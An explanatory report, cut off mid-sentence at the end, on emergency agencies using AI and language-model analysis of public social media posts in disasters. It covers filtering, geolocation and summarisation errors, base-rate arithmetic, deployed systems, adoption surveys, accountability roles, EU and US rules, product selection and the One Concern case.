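# Acting on AI analysis of public posts in disaster response: accountability, error and privacy

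## How public posts become a situational picture

A post-analysis system is software that collects public social media posts, sorts them, maps them and summarises them for an emergency agency. The output contributes to the agency's situational picture, which is its current account of what has happened, where, to whom, and what people need. This picture is usually a map, a list or a short report. Researchers and public bodies have built such systems for more than a decade. Newer ones use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that can classify posts, extract information from them and summarise them, following instructions in ordinary language.

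Agencies read posts because their usual sources leave gaps in the first hours. Phone lines jam when thousands of people call at once, and field crews can report only on the streets they have reached. The EU's Global Flood Awareness System forecasts floods well on large rivers, but weather observations are too sparse to calibrate it as finely for small ones, according to *Social Media Alerts can Improve, but not Replace Hydrological Models* (2020). People near the water post what they see, and *Spotlight* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, notes that some post instead of calling 911. In *Engage and Mobilize!* (Purohit, Buntain and colleagues, 2025), a county emergency planner said that pictures and videos had revealed many more flooded places than anyone was reporting.

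### One post in Wrenfield County

Wrenfield County, an invented example, has 120,000 residents, one river and two towns, Easton and Westfold, each with a Mill Street. Its emergency management office employs three people, and four boat crews cover the county. After overnight rain, the river overflows at 4:00 a.m., and by noon people have written 10,000 posts that might concern the flood. Of these, 200 are rescue requests, meaning posts that ask for people to be rescued, whether or not their claims are true. At 6:40 a.m., a woman who lives 200 miles away writes: "Water over the porch at my grandmother's on Mill Street, she can't do the stairs. 911 just rings. Please someone get to her."

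The software first fetches posts, and it gets only those that match its query. *Integrating Social Media into a Pan-European Flood Awareness System* (Lorini, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype in which a flood forecast starts the collection. Twice a day, a model identifies regions with a high probability of flood impacts in the next 48 hours. The software then requests tweets that carry coordinates inside those regions or name a city there with more than 80,000 inhabitants. The population threshold kept the query within Twitter's limits of 400 keywords and 25 map rectangles. This query would miss the Wrenfield post because the writer is far away and names only a street. Nobody at a later stage can notice a post that the query never fetched. Practitioners also told Purohit and colleagues that they struggle to collect important information from private platforms such as WhatsApp,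 WeChat and Nextdoor.

Suppose Wrenfield's system collects posts more broadly and picks up this one. The next step is to filter out posts unrelated to the flood. A filter that matches the word "flood" would drop the post about the grandmother, because her granddaughter never used the word. It would keep "my timeline is flooded with messages", an example from Lorini and colleagues. Their neural network made subtler mistakes, such as accepting posts about other kinds of natural disaster. The later operational version gives each tweet a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that it concerns a flood. Scores below 0.2 count as low and scores above 0.8 as high, according to *Flood Summary Products*, a product list from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An agency that raises its cut-off to exclude more irrelevant posts also risks losing more real reports.

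Classification sorts the remaining posts by kind: rescue request, damage, blocked road, offer of help, opinion. A classifier might label this post "damage" because it mentions the porch, or "complaint" because it mentions the unanswered phone. Denials are a known source of error. NICT, Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, gives the example of a post that uses the word "explosion" to deny that one happened, arguing that if it really had, Japan would be finished by now.

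Four measures describe how well this sorting works. The base rate is the share of genuine cases among all posts before sorting, which in Wrenfield is 200 in 10,000, or 2 per cent. Suppose the system flags 500 posts as rescue requests and 160 of them are genuine. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are labelled correctly, here 160 in 500, or 32 per cent. Recall is the share of genuine cases that the system flags, 160 in 200, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant posts that the system flags by mistake, 340 in 9,800, or about 3.5 per cent. A vendor could truthfully quote this false positive rate even though about two in three of the duty officer's alerts were wrong.

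Geolocation means working out the place a post refers to from its text, image or attached coordinates. Software typically picks out a place name, looks it up in a gazetteer (a database of names and coordinates) and selects the likeliest match. Wrenfield has two Mill Streets, so the pin may land in the wrong town. If the software relies on coordinates, it will place the post in the granddaughter's own city, and the European tool discards any tweet it locates outside the area being monitored. Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models*, note that coordinates are frequently missing or incorrect, and that a user may be somewhere other than the disaster. Five of the eleven practitioners whom Purohit and colleagues interviewed raised location as a critical problem. One said that staff wrote back to people to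 ask where they were, but people did not want to tell the government.

By eight o'clock, forty accounts have copied the post, and a neighbour has written about the same house in her own words. Merging should combine all these posts into one entry. To find duplicates, Lorini and colleagues counted the character edits needed to turn one message into another, divided by the combined length of the two, and subtracted the result from one. If the score was above 0.8, they treated the newer message as a duplicate. Two messages of equal length could therefore differ in almost 40 per cent of their characters and still be merged. Identically worded pleas for 14 Mill Street and 41 Mill Street would merge, leaving one household off the list. The neighbour's post would stay separate because its wording is different, so the grandmother would be counted twice. Copying also obscures a post's provenance,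 which means where it came from and whether a person or a machine wrote it, not whether it is true.

The same prototype ranked posts by their number of near-copies and kept the top hundred. In a test on the October 2018 floods in Calabria, southern Italy, the top post in one run had 194 near-copies and showed the Italian prime minister expressing concern. This ranking suits a regional overview, but it is nearly the reverse of what rescue work needs, because a stranded household's post ranks at the bottom if nobody has copied it.

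An LLM then summarises the morning's posts and might produce the line "Elderly resident trapped upstairs on Mill Street, Easton". The writer of the post did not say she was upstairs, and a woman who cannot manage stairs is more likely to be on the ground floor, where the water is. Easton was a guess based on the gazetteer, but the summary presents it as fact. The summary also omits that the writer is a relative far away, who may be relying on an old phone call.

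Display is the last step and the one officers see. The European tool colours regions grey, orange or red according to the ratio of relevant tweets. The colour therefore measures posting, and a valley without power or signal stays grey even if it is badly hit. On a street-level map, a guessed location looks as exact as a surveyed address, and a request for help posted at 6:40 may still appear at noon, hours after a neighbour has brought the person to safety. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence gives reason to doubt it, makes these errors harder to catch.

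### What language models changed

Keyword lists were quick to set up and easy to correct, but they matched words without regard to meaning. Trained classifiers did better but needed labelled examples. Lorini and colleagues used more than 7,000 messages in four languages, with three people independently labelling each message. Their classifiers were less accurate in a language they had not been trained on. In one configuration, 95 per cent of the messages that the German classifier flagged were about floods. When they trained it only on English, French and Spanish messages, the figure fell to 59 per cent, and adding 300 German examples raised it to 93. The improvement for English was much smaller, from 59 to 67 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a full English training set.

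An LLM removes much of that preparation. A Wrenfield officer can ask for every post in which someone needs rescue and cannot walk, along with the street and the exact words, and get a usable list without anyone having labelled examples of that category. The model can identify a post about water over a porch as a report of flooding. It can also handle several languages, write the summary and answer follow-up questions.

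Developers have tended to combine old and new methods. Belcastro and colleagues use BERT, an earlier kind of language model that labels text but does not write it, to tag each post by content, sentiment, emotion, type of event and place. GPT-4 then turns selected posts into separate reports for the press, police, firefighters and others, and a chatbot lets staff ask questions about the results. The team judged these reports better than the ones ChatGPT wrote from raw posts. They worked from an archive of tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019, which is an easier test than a live flood with a partial feed. A team at Texas A&M University instead adapted an LLM to label each post by event type, informativeness and humanitarian content in one pass. As of November 2026 nobody had used that system in an active disaster, according to Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to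 improve crisis communication* (2026).

LLMs also make different kinds of errors from keyword filters. When a filter misses a relevant post, someone can find the missing word and add it. An LLM's wrong sentence is still grammatical, specific and plausible, so an officer can detect the mistake only by checking the original post.

### Systems in use

Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) released D-SUMM, a disaster information summariser, for public trial in October 2016. The software extracted reports of damage and need from Twitter, grouped those with nearly the same meaning, and arranged them by area and category in a list or on a map. The designers wanted the summary to fit on about one sheet of A4. According to NICT, responders used D-SUMM during the torrential rains in northern Kyushu in July 2017, and the electronics company NEC began selling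 a service with the same technology in July 2020. The public trial ended in March 2024.

D-SUMM took in a tenth of Japanese posts, so most individual pleas presumably never reached it. It still extracted 16,739 reports in the 24 hours after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, of which 1,091 sought rescue, some of them falsely. The comparable figures for the Kumamoto earthquake of 2016 were 19,095 and 573. These counts come from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024). The share of reports seeking rescue rose from 3 per cent in 2016 to 6.5 per cent in 2024, so a base rate from one disaster may not hold for the next. The software also flagged reports that other posts contradicted.

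NICT came to see that relying on whatever people chose to post had limits. From 2018 it worked with partners on a chatbot that asks residents for information directly, and 10,000 people took part in a trial in Kobe in January 2020.

The European Commission's tool has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a forecast flood is happening and roughly where. Its Joint Research Centre (JRC) built the 2019 prototype to add a layer of tweets to the European Flood Awareness System, which serves national authorities and the EU's emergency coordination centre. In the Calabria case, the forecast triggered collection on 4 October 2018, a day before the predicted peak, and the software had gathered 14,347 tweets by midnight on the 7th. The classifier placed 3,857 relevant tweets within the region when it was trained with 300 Italian examples, and 2,847 when it was trained without them. Both maps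 gave a fair outline of the affected area, but they were not precise enough to direct a boat crew to a particular house and were not designed to be.

A successor called SMDRM (Social Media for Disaster Risk Management) handles images as well as text and covers storms, earthquakes and fires. It was first put to real use after the 2021 Haiti earthquake, according to a 2022 JRC article republished by UN-SPIDER, a United Nations programme for disaster information. Its code is publicly available. ECMWF still lists the tweet layer among its flood products, but the layer may not be receiving data reliably, because X has restricted free access to its data since the JRC designed the tool. The Disaster Risk Management Knowledge Centre's *Social media-driven disaster risk management* lists checking posts and fitting them into existing crisis workflows as persisting problems in its programme for a March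 2025 workshop on generative AI and other tools.

Commercial alert services are the option most likely to reach an agency without programmers. Dataminr, a US company, scans public posts and other open sources and sends subscribers short alerts about events as they break. The vendor handles collection, filtering and classification, which is attractive to a county office of three people, but the county usually cannot see what the vendor's software discarded. That bears on accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study for the research institute RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) counted 1,179 AI products of possible use to emergency managers, nearly all with some privacy risk.

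### How common the practice is

Most agencies use social media, but far fewer use it to find out what is going on, so figures on overall use need careful reading. Purohit and colleagues surveyed emergency practitioners in the United States and Europe between March and September 2022 and analysed 153 responses. Over 75 per cent said their agency used social media daily or weekly. Public communication was the most common purpose, with a third of the answers. Some 24 per cent named monitoring during an incident, and under 20 per cent named continuous monitoring. Respondents rated social media highly for judging the extent and impact of a disaster, but less highly for working out what victims need, which is harder and matters most to a rescue team.

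The survey's sample has weaknesses. Participants volunteered through professional networks, 47 per cent of them worked in the United States and 36 per cent in Portugal, and some questions received as few as 83 answers. The survey closed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it describes practice before LLMs. Its findings on obstacles are probably less dated. In 36 per cent of responses, the most critical barrier was lack of staff or management support, and in 29 per cent it was unverified information.

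More recent US figures cover AI in general. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) surveyed agencies between August 2024 and March 2025 and received responses from 37 states and 1,689 local agencies, just under a quarter of the local agencies contacted. Among the local respondents, 96 per cent had access to social media accounts. Only 23 per cent had access to "artificial intelligence resources", about half of them through another body such as the state, and another 22 per cent did not know whether they had access. Among the states, 58 per cent had access to AI resources, mostly through other bodies.

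Access to AI is a loose measure, since it would include an office that can use a chatbot to draft grant applications but has never used software to analyse public posts. The share of local agencies running a post-analysis system must therefore be lower than 23 per cent, perhaps much lower, but Argonne did not ask about it. Jensen and colleagues, using material gathered between October 2025 and March 2026, concluded that most state and local offices were still in the earliest stages of adopting AI.

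Access to AI rose with population, from 20 per cent in jurisdictions of under 50,000 people to 52 per cent in those of more than half a million. In the middle band, which includes counties like Wrenfield, it was 34 per cent. Staffing also rose with population. Across all the local agencies in the study, 57 per cent had one permanent full-time employee or none, so in many counties the person who would check the map of posts is also running the response.

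## Deciding what the analysis may be used for and who answers for it

An officer who reads a summary line such as "Elderly resident trapped upstairs on Mill Street, Easton" may watch Easton more closely, make a phone call, move a name up a list or launch a boat. If the line is wrong, watching Easton more closely does little harm, but a boat sent there may be unavailable when someone in Westfold needs it. An agency has to decide before a disaster which of these steps its staff may take based on public posts. Otherwise the duty officer will decide during the disaster, probably without realizing it.

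### Four uses of the same software

The more influence a use gives the software over where crews go, the more authority the person approving it needs.

| Use | What the software supplies | What staff do before a crew moves | Who should approve the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background awareness | Trends, maps and summaries for whole areas | Compare them with river gauges, calls and field reports | Head of the emergency office |
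| Leads for staff to check | Single posts that may be rescue requests | Confirm each one by another route | Head of the office, who also names a checker for every shift |
| Ranking of needs | A list ordered by urgency | Review the order and change it where it looks wrong | The official who commands the response, in writing |
| Direct dispatch | An alert that sends a crew | Nothing | The authority that runs the rescue service, by formal decision |

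When the analysis is used for background awareness, an officer sees that posts about water are increasing in Easton, checks the river gauge and perhaps moves a crew closer. A false alarm wastes some attention or a drive. A lack of posts is more dangerous, because an officer who takes it to mean little need will be slowest to check the places that lost power first. The head of the office can approve this use without anyone else's agreement, on the condition that nobody gives an area less attention because it is quiet online.

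Checking all 500 of Wrenfield's flagged posts at three minutes each takes 25 hours, or more than eight hours for each of the three employees. Each false lead wastes three minutes of that time. A household whose post is missed is roughly where it would have been without the software, still able to ring 911 or shout to a neighbour, unless the county has moved staff off the phones to check leads. Whoever checks a lead needs authority to contact the writer, ring the neighbours and pass a confirmed request straight to dispatch.

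When software ranks requests, its mistakes delay help for the people it wrongly moves down the list. Suppose staff have confirmed the 160 genuine requests among Wrenfield's flagged posts, each boat collects one household at a time, and a round trip takes 45 minutes. The four boats will need 30 hours. A household ranked fourth gets a boat at once, while one ranked 150th waits nearly 28 hours. A model that misclassifies "she can't do the stairs" as a complaint about housing could move the grandmother from near the front of the queue towards the back, without her ever knowing there was a queue. Deciding who waits is already the commander's job, so the commander should approve the ranking criteria as well as the use of ranking.

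Direct dispatch removes the check. If Wrenfield sent a boat to every flagged post, the 340 false ones would occupy all four crews for nearly 64 hours, and each of those trips would put a crew on floodwater needlessly. No county should approve direct dispatch based on posts alone while two in three alerts are wrong.

Staff can go from checking leads to following a ranking without anyone approving the change, because a tired officer starts at the top of the list. If the software sorts leads by its own confidence score, staff first check the posts that are easiest for it to classify, and crews reach those houses first. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, makes the change harder to notice. Sorting leads by time of posting is cruder, but everyone in the room understands what that order means and what it leaves out.

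### The case for and the case against

The case for using these systems comes mainly from people who run small emergency offices and the researchers who interview them. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, interviewed 32 professionals across the United States and described pervasive staffing problems and shrinking funds in a job that requires quick decisions under uncertainty. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, produced by a US national laboratory for the Department of Homeland Security, found that poor handling of data for situational awareness (knowing what is happening during an incident) hampers communication, resource allocation and real-time decisions. Their finding covers all kinds of emergency data, so it supports better tools in general more than it supports using AI to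 analyse public posts.

Members of the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) named translation, transcription and triage of emergency communications among the tasks where AI could provide the most value. These tasks involve messages that call centres already receive and must answer, whereas analysing public posts is extra work that an agency chooses to take on.

Supporters also point to the harm of doing nothing. When phone lines are full, some of Wrenfield's 200 rescue requests may come from people who have reached nobody else, and a county that reads no posts will miss them all. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the 200 had no other way to get help, which will vary between disasters.

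The fullest account of what practitioners want and fear comes from workshops run by Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) describes workshops and interviews held between December 2025 and March 2026 with 49 participants from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns named situational awareness as their greatest challenge more often than any other task, whatever the size of their jurisdiction. A rural emergency manager spoke of "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise" to find what partners needed to know. Participants feared that they would misjudge a key sign in this noise, and so fail to act or do the wrong thing.

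Later workshops produced a list of 40 promising uses for AI. Participants most often gave the highest value to uses that support situational awareness, especially prediction and the synthesis of information. The list includes both monitoring news and social media and matching needs with resources, which is much higher on the ladder.

The same people also made many of the arguments against using AI. They doubted that current models were accurate or that privacy would be protected, and they worried about misuse, loss of oversight and weaker human judgement. Several expected AI to weaken the experience and empathy on which the profession depends. Managers feared that less experienced staff would miss errors in a model's output and base recommendations on them. Some participants already used LLMs through personal accounts and entered only public information because they did not know how the companies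 stored their data. That rule would not protect people who post rescue requests. Their posts are public, so an officer could follow the rule and still paste a stranger's address and medical condition into a personal chatbot account.

The survey by Purohit and colleagues showed that practitioners also object to unverified sources. A 911 caller can answer questions, but the writer of a post may be unavailable, mistaken or far from the emergency.

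People who have to pay for these products worry about depending on a vendor. Emergency managers told Foubert and colleagues that commercial products were extremely costly and usually served narrow purposes. Greenberg and Anderson list a product's long-term commitments and how easily an agency could leave among the things to examine before buying. Losing a vendor does more harm the more an agency relies on the analysis. If the service fails or a platform cuts off its data, a county that uses posts for background awareness loses a map. A county that has let the software rank needs for three years loses its method of deciding who gets help first, and the staff who remember the old method may have retired.

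The workshop evidence has limits. The Markle Foundation launched the project, with Aspen Digital and RAND as partners, to advance AI in emergency management, so people with no interest in AI had little reason to attend. Fourteen jurisdictions is also a small sample. The workshops are good evidence of what practitioners hope and fear, but not of whether any product works. When experts listed their criteria for choosing an AI tool, they mentioned performance and cost most often, while the risk of error or misuse came only eleventh out of fourteen.

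Much of the disagreement goes away once each side specifies which level of use it means. A staff shortage is a strong reason to use software to find leads but a weak reason to use it to rank needs, because the offices with the fewest people are also the least able to notice a bad ranking. A county like Wrenfield could reasonably start with background awareness, then add only as many leads as its checker can review in a shift.

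### Who answers, and to whom

One of the guiding principles from the workshops is that "public officials retain accountability for decisions based on AI outputs". Greenberg and Anderson illustrate it with a jurisdiction that uses an LLM to assess its emergency plans and has an experienced planner validate the results. The planner may have days to do this. The principle is sound, but it doesn't specify which official is accountable or to whom.

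Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, covers both questions in his definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor, who must give an explanation, and a forum, the person or body that can question and judge the actor and impose consequences. In Wrenfield, the actor might be the emergency director, and the forum might be the elected county board, an auditor or a court.

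Several things that agencies call accountability fail this test. A county that publishes a web page about its AI is being open, but the page gives nobody a way to question the county. A vendor answers to the county under its contract but does not have to explain itself to the grandmother's family. Software cannot be the actor because it has no job, budget or reputation to lose, even if an LLM can write a fluent justification for ranking one house above another.

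The definition also explains why an agency should name people in advance. Suppose a boat goes to the wrong Mill Street. The vendor's engineers built the place matching, a county employee chose the cut-off score, the duty officer accepted the pin and the crew followed orders. Each can truthfully say that someone else contributed to the error. Making four appointments before the software goes live prevents most of this blame-shifting.

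The owner of the decision should be the official who already answers for rescue work. This official approves the permitted uses, can suspend the system at any time, and afterwards explains its use to the forum that holds them to account. A head of IT who is responsible for the software but has no authority over the rescue boats cannot justify where they were sent.

The checker decides whether a post is good enough to act on, and needs the power to reject it even when the system shows an alert and a supervisor is impatient. The agency has to appoint a checker for every shift, because one person would be off duty for most of a three-day flood.

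The data officer decides which posts and personal details the agency may collect, who may see them and when staff must delete them, under whatever data protection law applies. Someone outside the emergency office can do this job and will find it easier to refuse a request.

The vendor contact is a county employee who has the name and night-time number of an engineer at the company. The contact hears about changes to the model before they take effect and can have a feature switched off during an incident. Without such a contact, the county may find the company's support line closed during an overnight incident.

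In Wrenfield's office of three, the director can take responsibility for the decision while the other two alternate as checker, and whoever is off shift can be the vendor contact. The county's records officer can look after the data. Dividing the roles is harder in smaller offices, and Argonne's survey found that nearly a quarter of local agencies have no dedicated staff. An agency with one employee or none could borrow a checker from a neighbouring county or the state under a written agreement. If it cannot, it should use the analysis only for background awareness, because any higher use requires more staff than it has.

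### Where the EU's AI Act places each use

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates systems largely according to their purpose. Agencies may use a system that the Act classes as high-risk, but the provider and the user take on duties that include accuracy and human oversight. The high-risk list includes systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" and systems used to dispatch first responders or to set priorities in dispatching them (European Union, 2024).

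Whether the entry covers posts depends partly on what counts as an emergency call, which lawmakers did not define. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draws on EU telecoms law, where an emergency communication is one between a person and the centre that answers emergency calls, made to get help. It can be a text or a video. The woman who posted about her grandmother was writing to anyone who might read it, so her post is probably not an emergency call. A message sent directly to an emergency centre that invites such messages would be much closer to one.

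The dispatch part of the entry can cover systems that work without an emergency call. Under the draft guidelines, a system that warns of an emergency without a call falls within the entry only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. Systems used only for background awareness therefore fall outside it. The European Commission gives the example of software that processes social media feeds to detect a new trending topic.

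Leads are harder to place, because the Commission's examples support different answers. It exempts a tool that shows a commander where casualties are and what their body temperature is, reasoning that the tool arranges facts without ranking who should come first. But a tool that marks a waiting call as life-threatening counts as high-risk, even though a human call-taker decides what to do. A plain list of posts with their locations resembles the casualty display. Adding a red "life-threatening" label makes it more like the tool for waiting calls, and if the label is meant to direct crews, it may not matter that the message was a post rather than a call.

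A system that dispatches boats directly is high-risk on any reading of the entry. One that ranks rescue requests to decide the order in which boats go out most likely falls under it too, since it sets priorities in dispatching. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system recommends where to allocate staff in a wildfire, even though humans make the decision. The Commission exempts as preparatory a tool that interprets weather risk before a probable emergency so that analysts and a commander can decide where to place resources. A vendor could cite that exemption, but the exempt tool assesses hazards before anyone is in danger, while a ranking of rescue requests compares people who are already waiting.

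Having a person confirm the output does not change the system's classification. The European Commission counts human involvement only as evidence that the software's task is narrow or preparatory. An agency also cannot avoid the classification by buying the classifier, the mapping tool and the ranking tool separately, because the Commission assesses a combined system as a whole. The exemptions do not apply if a system profiles people, and software may well be doing that when it infers from someone's posts that she is old, ill or unable to walk.

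An agency that puts a system to a higher-risk use after buying it can take on duties it never planned for. If a city buys a trend monitor and begins ranking rescue requests with it, the city has changed the system's purpose, and under the Act it may become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor must then normally hand over documentation and explain known failures. The text of the 2026 amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts a vendor that clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a buyer should check the contract for such a statement.

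Those amendments also postponed the main high-risk duties, which were due to apply in August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list that includes emergency dispatch. A later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in certain regulated products. Lawmakers explained in the recitals (European Union, 2026) that technical standards and national oversight arrangements were running late.

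The duties apply to systems in service before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A European fire service that buys a ranking tool in early 2027 therefore has up to three and a half years before it must comply.

The placement of each rung is still provisional. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, the Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and closed the consultation on 23 July, and the final version is expected by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national regulators to follow them.

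### Rules for US federal agencies

The AI Act does not apply to an American county handling its own floods. The closest US counterpart is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety or access to critical government services. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for action in the safety-critical functions of emergency services. It presumes the same for social media monitoring in law enforcement, so the presumption would also apply to a federal police unit using similar software.

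The phrase "principal basis" distinguishes the four uses fairly well. A trend map that an officer compares with river gauges is rarely the principal basis for a decision. If a checker rings a household and confirms that water is in the house, the phone call is the basis for sending a boat, and the post only prompted the call. A ranking that crews follow is a principal basis, and so is an automatic dispatch. As in the EU, human oversight does not remove the label. The American test depends on how the output is used in practice, so a federal team that gradually stops checking leads and starts following the order of the list could meet the test without changing its policy.

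Federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer a way to give feedback and, where appropriate, a human review and an appeal. An appeal is little help to someone who needs urgent rescue, so two other requirements are more useful for rescue work. A reviewer who had no part in developing the system must examine the impact assessment, and a named individual must then sign to accept the risk. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to have the risk accepted by officials who answer for the outcome of the mission, which is also the best way to choose the person who answers for an analysis of public posts.

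Small pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out when possible. Trying out a ranking tool during one flood might look like a pilot, but the people on the list could hardly opt out.

Each federal agency also publishes an inventory of its AI uses, which shows how these rules work in practice. A January 2025 copy of the Department of Homeland Security's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 10 uses for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the department. An earlier edition included machine learning for FEMA's geospatial damage assessments, according to the trade site Potomac Officers Club. Estimating damage across an area is closer to background awareness than to rescue. The department issued new editions in January and July 2026, so a county looking for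 a federal precedent should consult FEMA's entries in the July edition.

Law enforcement, not emergency work, was the department's most common use of AI in its January 2026 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). By July, more than 50 of the department's AI uses counted as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Since January, the department had retired one use close to rescue work, a Coast Guard tool for detecting people in distress in the water. The January inventory had called the tool a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2024.

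The department was slow to show that it was following the rules. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place or stop using the tool, and the department posted its updated account in July. FedScoop found that the department had downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and had erased the risk information it had published. This is weak accountability by Bovens's standard. The department did give an account, and outside analysts questioned it, but the account was late and had gaps. The main sanction in the memorandum is that an agency must stop using its own tool, and the agency decides when that applies.

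Neither the memorandum nor the inventory binds Wrenfield, because both cover only federal executive agencies. If FEMA sent the county a ranking of flooded streets, FEMA would have to follow the memorandum in producing it, but the county could use the ranking however it liked within state and local law. Wrenfield can still copy the parts that take little time. A neighbouring county's emergency manager could spend an afternoon reviewing the plan, and the director could then sign a single page listing the permitted uses, the names of the four people, and who may suspend the system.

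## Choosing a product and testing it before a disaster

Once a county has listed the permitted uses and named the people responsible, it has to pick a product, and vendors' websites offer little information to help it choose. The broadest survey of the market was carried out for RAND by Jensen and colleagues. They used LLMs, company databases, web searches, conference exhibitor lists and recommendations to find 1,892 candidate AI products. After they removed duplicates and anything out of scope, 1,179 products from 717 companies remained. LLM-based software then collected information on each product's features from public sources, and automated checks and human reviewers verified the results.

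The survey describes what vendors offer, but the team did not observe how well any product performs. The survey probably missed some products because searching with LLMs favours companies with a strong online presence. More than 40 per cent of the products are general-purpose tools with no features designed for emergencies. The figures still show buyers which questions they are unlikely to find answered on a vendor's website.

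Connectivity is one thing to check when choosing a product. About 78 per cent of the products work only while online, 11 per cent can tolerate short interruptions, and 10 per cent work fully offline. No system can collect new posts without a connection, so the county needs to know whether staff can still read the last map and list when the connection drops. The vendor's servers can also fail while the county's connection is fine, especially if the servers are in the disaster area.

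A county should also ask whether a company offers round-the-clock technical help. Of the companies in the survey, 68 per cent do not advertise it, though some may provide it on request.

Almost none of the products come with independent assurance. For fewer than 1 per cent, the vendor claims to follow ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, two leading standards for governing AI. Outside auditors can certify a company under the ISO standard, but the NIST framework has no certification, so a buyer has to rely on the vendor's claim. An ISO certificate covers how a company manages its AI and does not measure how many rescue requests its software finds.

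The full cost is hard to learn in advance. Most vendors publish no prices, and Jensen and colleagues could not compile figures they trusted even after searching council minutes and purchasing schedules. About one product in five is an add-on that works only with another product. About 62 per cent of products need technical work to connect to the buyer's systems, and an office of three people would probably have to pay someone else to do it.

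Nearly three-quarters of the products have documented use at several sites or in several countries, and only 5 per cent are still pilots. Wide use is weak evidence of quality, but it means a buyer can consult existing users. Wrenfield's director can ask for the names of those sites and phone the duty officers there. The most useful question is what the software got wrong in the last real incident, and an officer who cannot name any errors has probably not been checking for them.

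### One Concern

One Concern, a Silicon Valley start-up, sold several American cities a map that predicted earthquake damage block by block. The product did not analyse posts, but the cities had to judge it without being able to see how it worked, and for a disaster that had not happened yet. A county buying a system that analyses public posts has the same problem.

San Francisco paid $148,000 for the first two years. The city's emergency director at the time expected the predictions to determine where the city sent resources, without engineers inspecting the damage first. This account comes from *This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response May Be Too Good*, an August 2019 New York Times article based on interviews with more than three dozen people, including current and former employees.

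The company's chief executive had repeatedly described the product as 85 per cent accurate within 15 minutes of an earthquake. A spokeswoman gave a figure of 78 per cent, from tests on three earthquakes. Both figures referred to how often the software put a block's damage in the right category. Zachary Lipton, who studies machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said the number meant nothing without details of the testing and a comparison with simple predictors such as a building's age. If 80 per cent of blocks were undamaged after an earthquake, a map that marked every block "undamaged" would be 80 per cent accurate but useless to rescuers.

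Outsiders could not settle the matter because One Concern had not published its results in peer-reviewed journals and kept its methods secret for competitive reasons. Gregory Deierlein, a Stanford earthquake engineer who had consulted for the company, told the broadcaster KQED that, like many start-ups, it was not fully transparent.

A local official could recognise the errors that came to light. T.J. McDonald, of Seattle's emergency management office, ran a simulated earthquake and saw that a large Costco store was greyed out. The software relied largely on residential census data, so it had skipped many commercial areas. It also counted each flat in a high-rise as a separate building, which inflated the number of destroyed buildings. The company revised the product twice, which added the Costco but removed the whole University of Washington. Each version gave very different damage predictions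 for the same earthquake. City staff had to redo most of a nearly finished plan for sheltering displaced residents because they had based it on the first version.

One Concern replied that frequent revision was normal in Silicon Valley and helped customers. Its chief executive said that the company never told responders to replace their own judgement, and that he had repeatedly asked cities for better building data. His point about data is fair, since a model can't place a building that is missing from its records. But San Francisco's original plan shows that officials who trust a map may give little weight to a vendor's advice about judgement. The city's next emergency director ended the contract, citing the cost and the difficulty of validating the data. Seattle kept the service, partly because an insurance company was paying for it.

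McDonald found these faults without seeing any code, because he knew the city and tried the product on places he could check. A county can test a product on posts in the same way. It should also keep its test and repeat it after every update, or it will not notice when a fix for one street causes an error on another.

### Why rare requests produce so many false alarms

Accuracy figures are especially misleading when the posts an agency wants to find are rare. Suppose the Wrenfield flood lasts three days and the county uses a broader query, which collects 100,000 posts. Of these, 500 are genuine rescue requests, a base rate of 0.5 per cent.

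A vendor offers software with a recall of 92 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent. It finds 460 of the 500 requests. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,500 irrelevant posts, which is 1,990. The duty officer therefore receives 2,450 alerts, and only 19 per cent of them are rescue requests. The general formula is:

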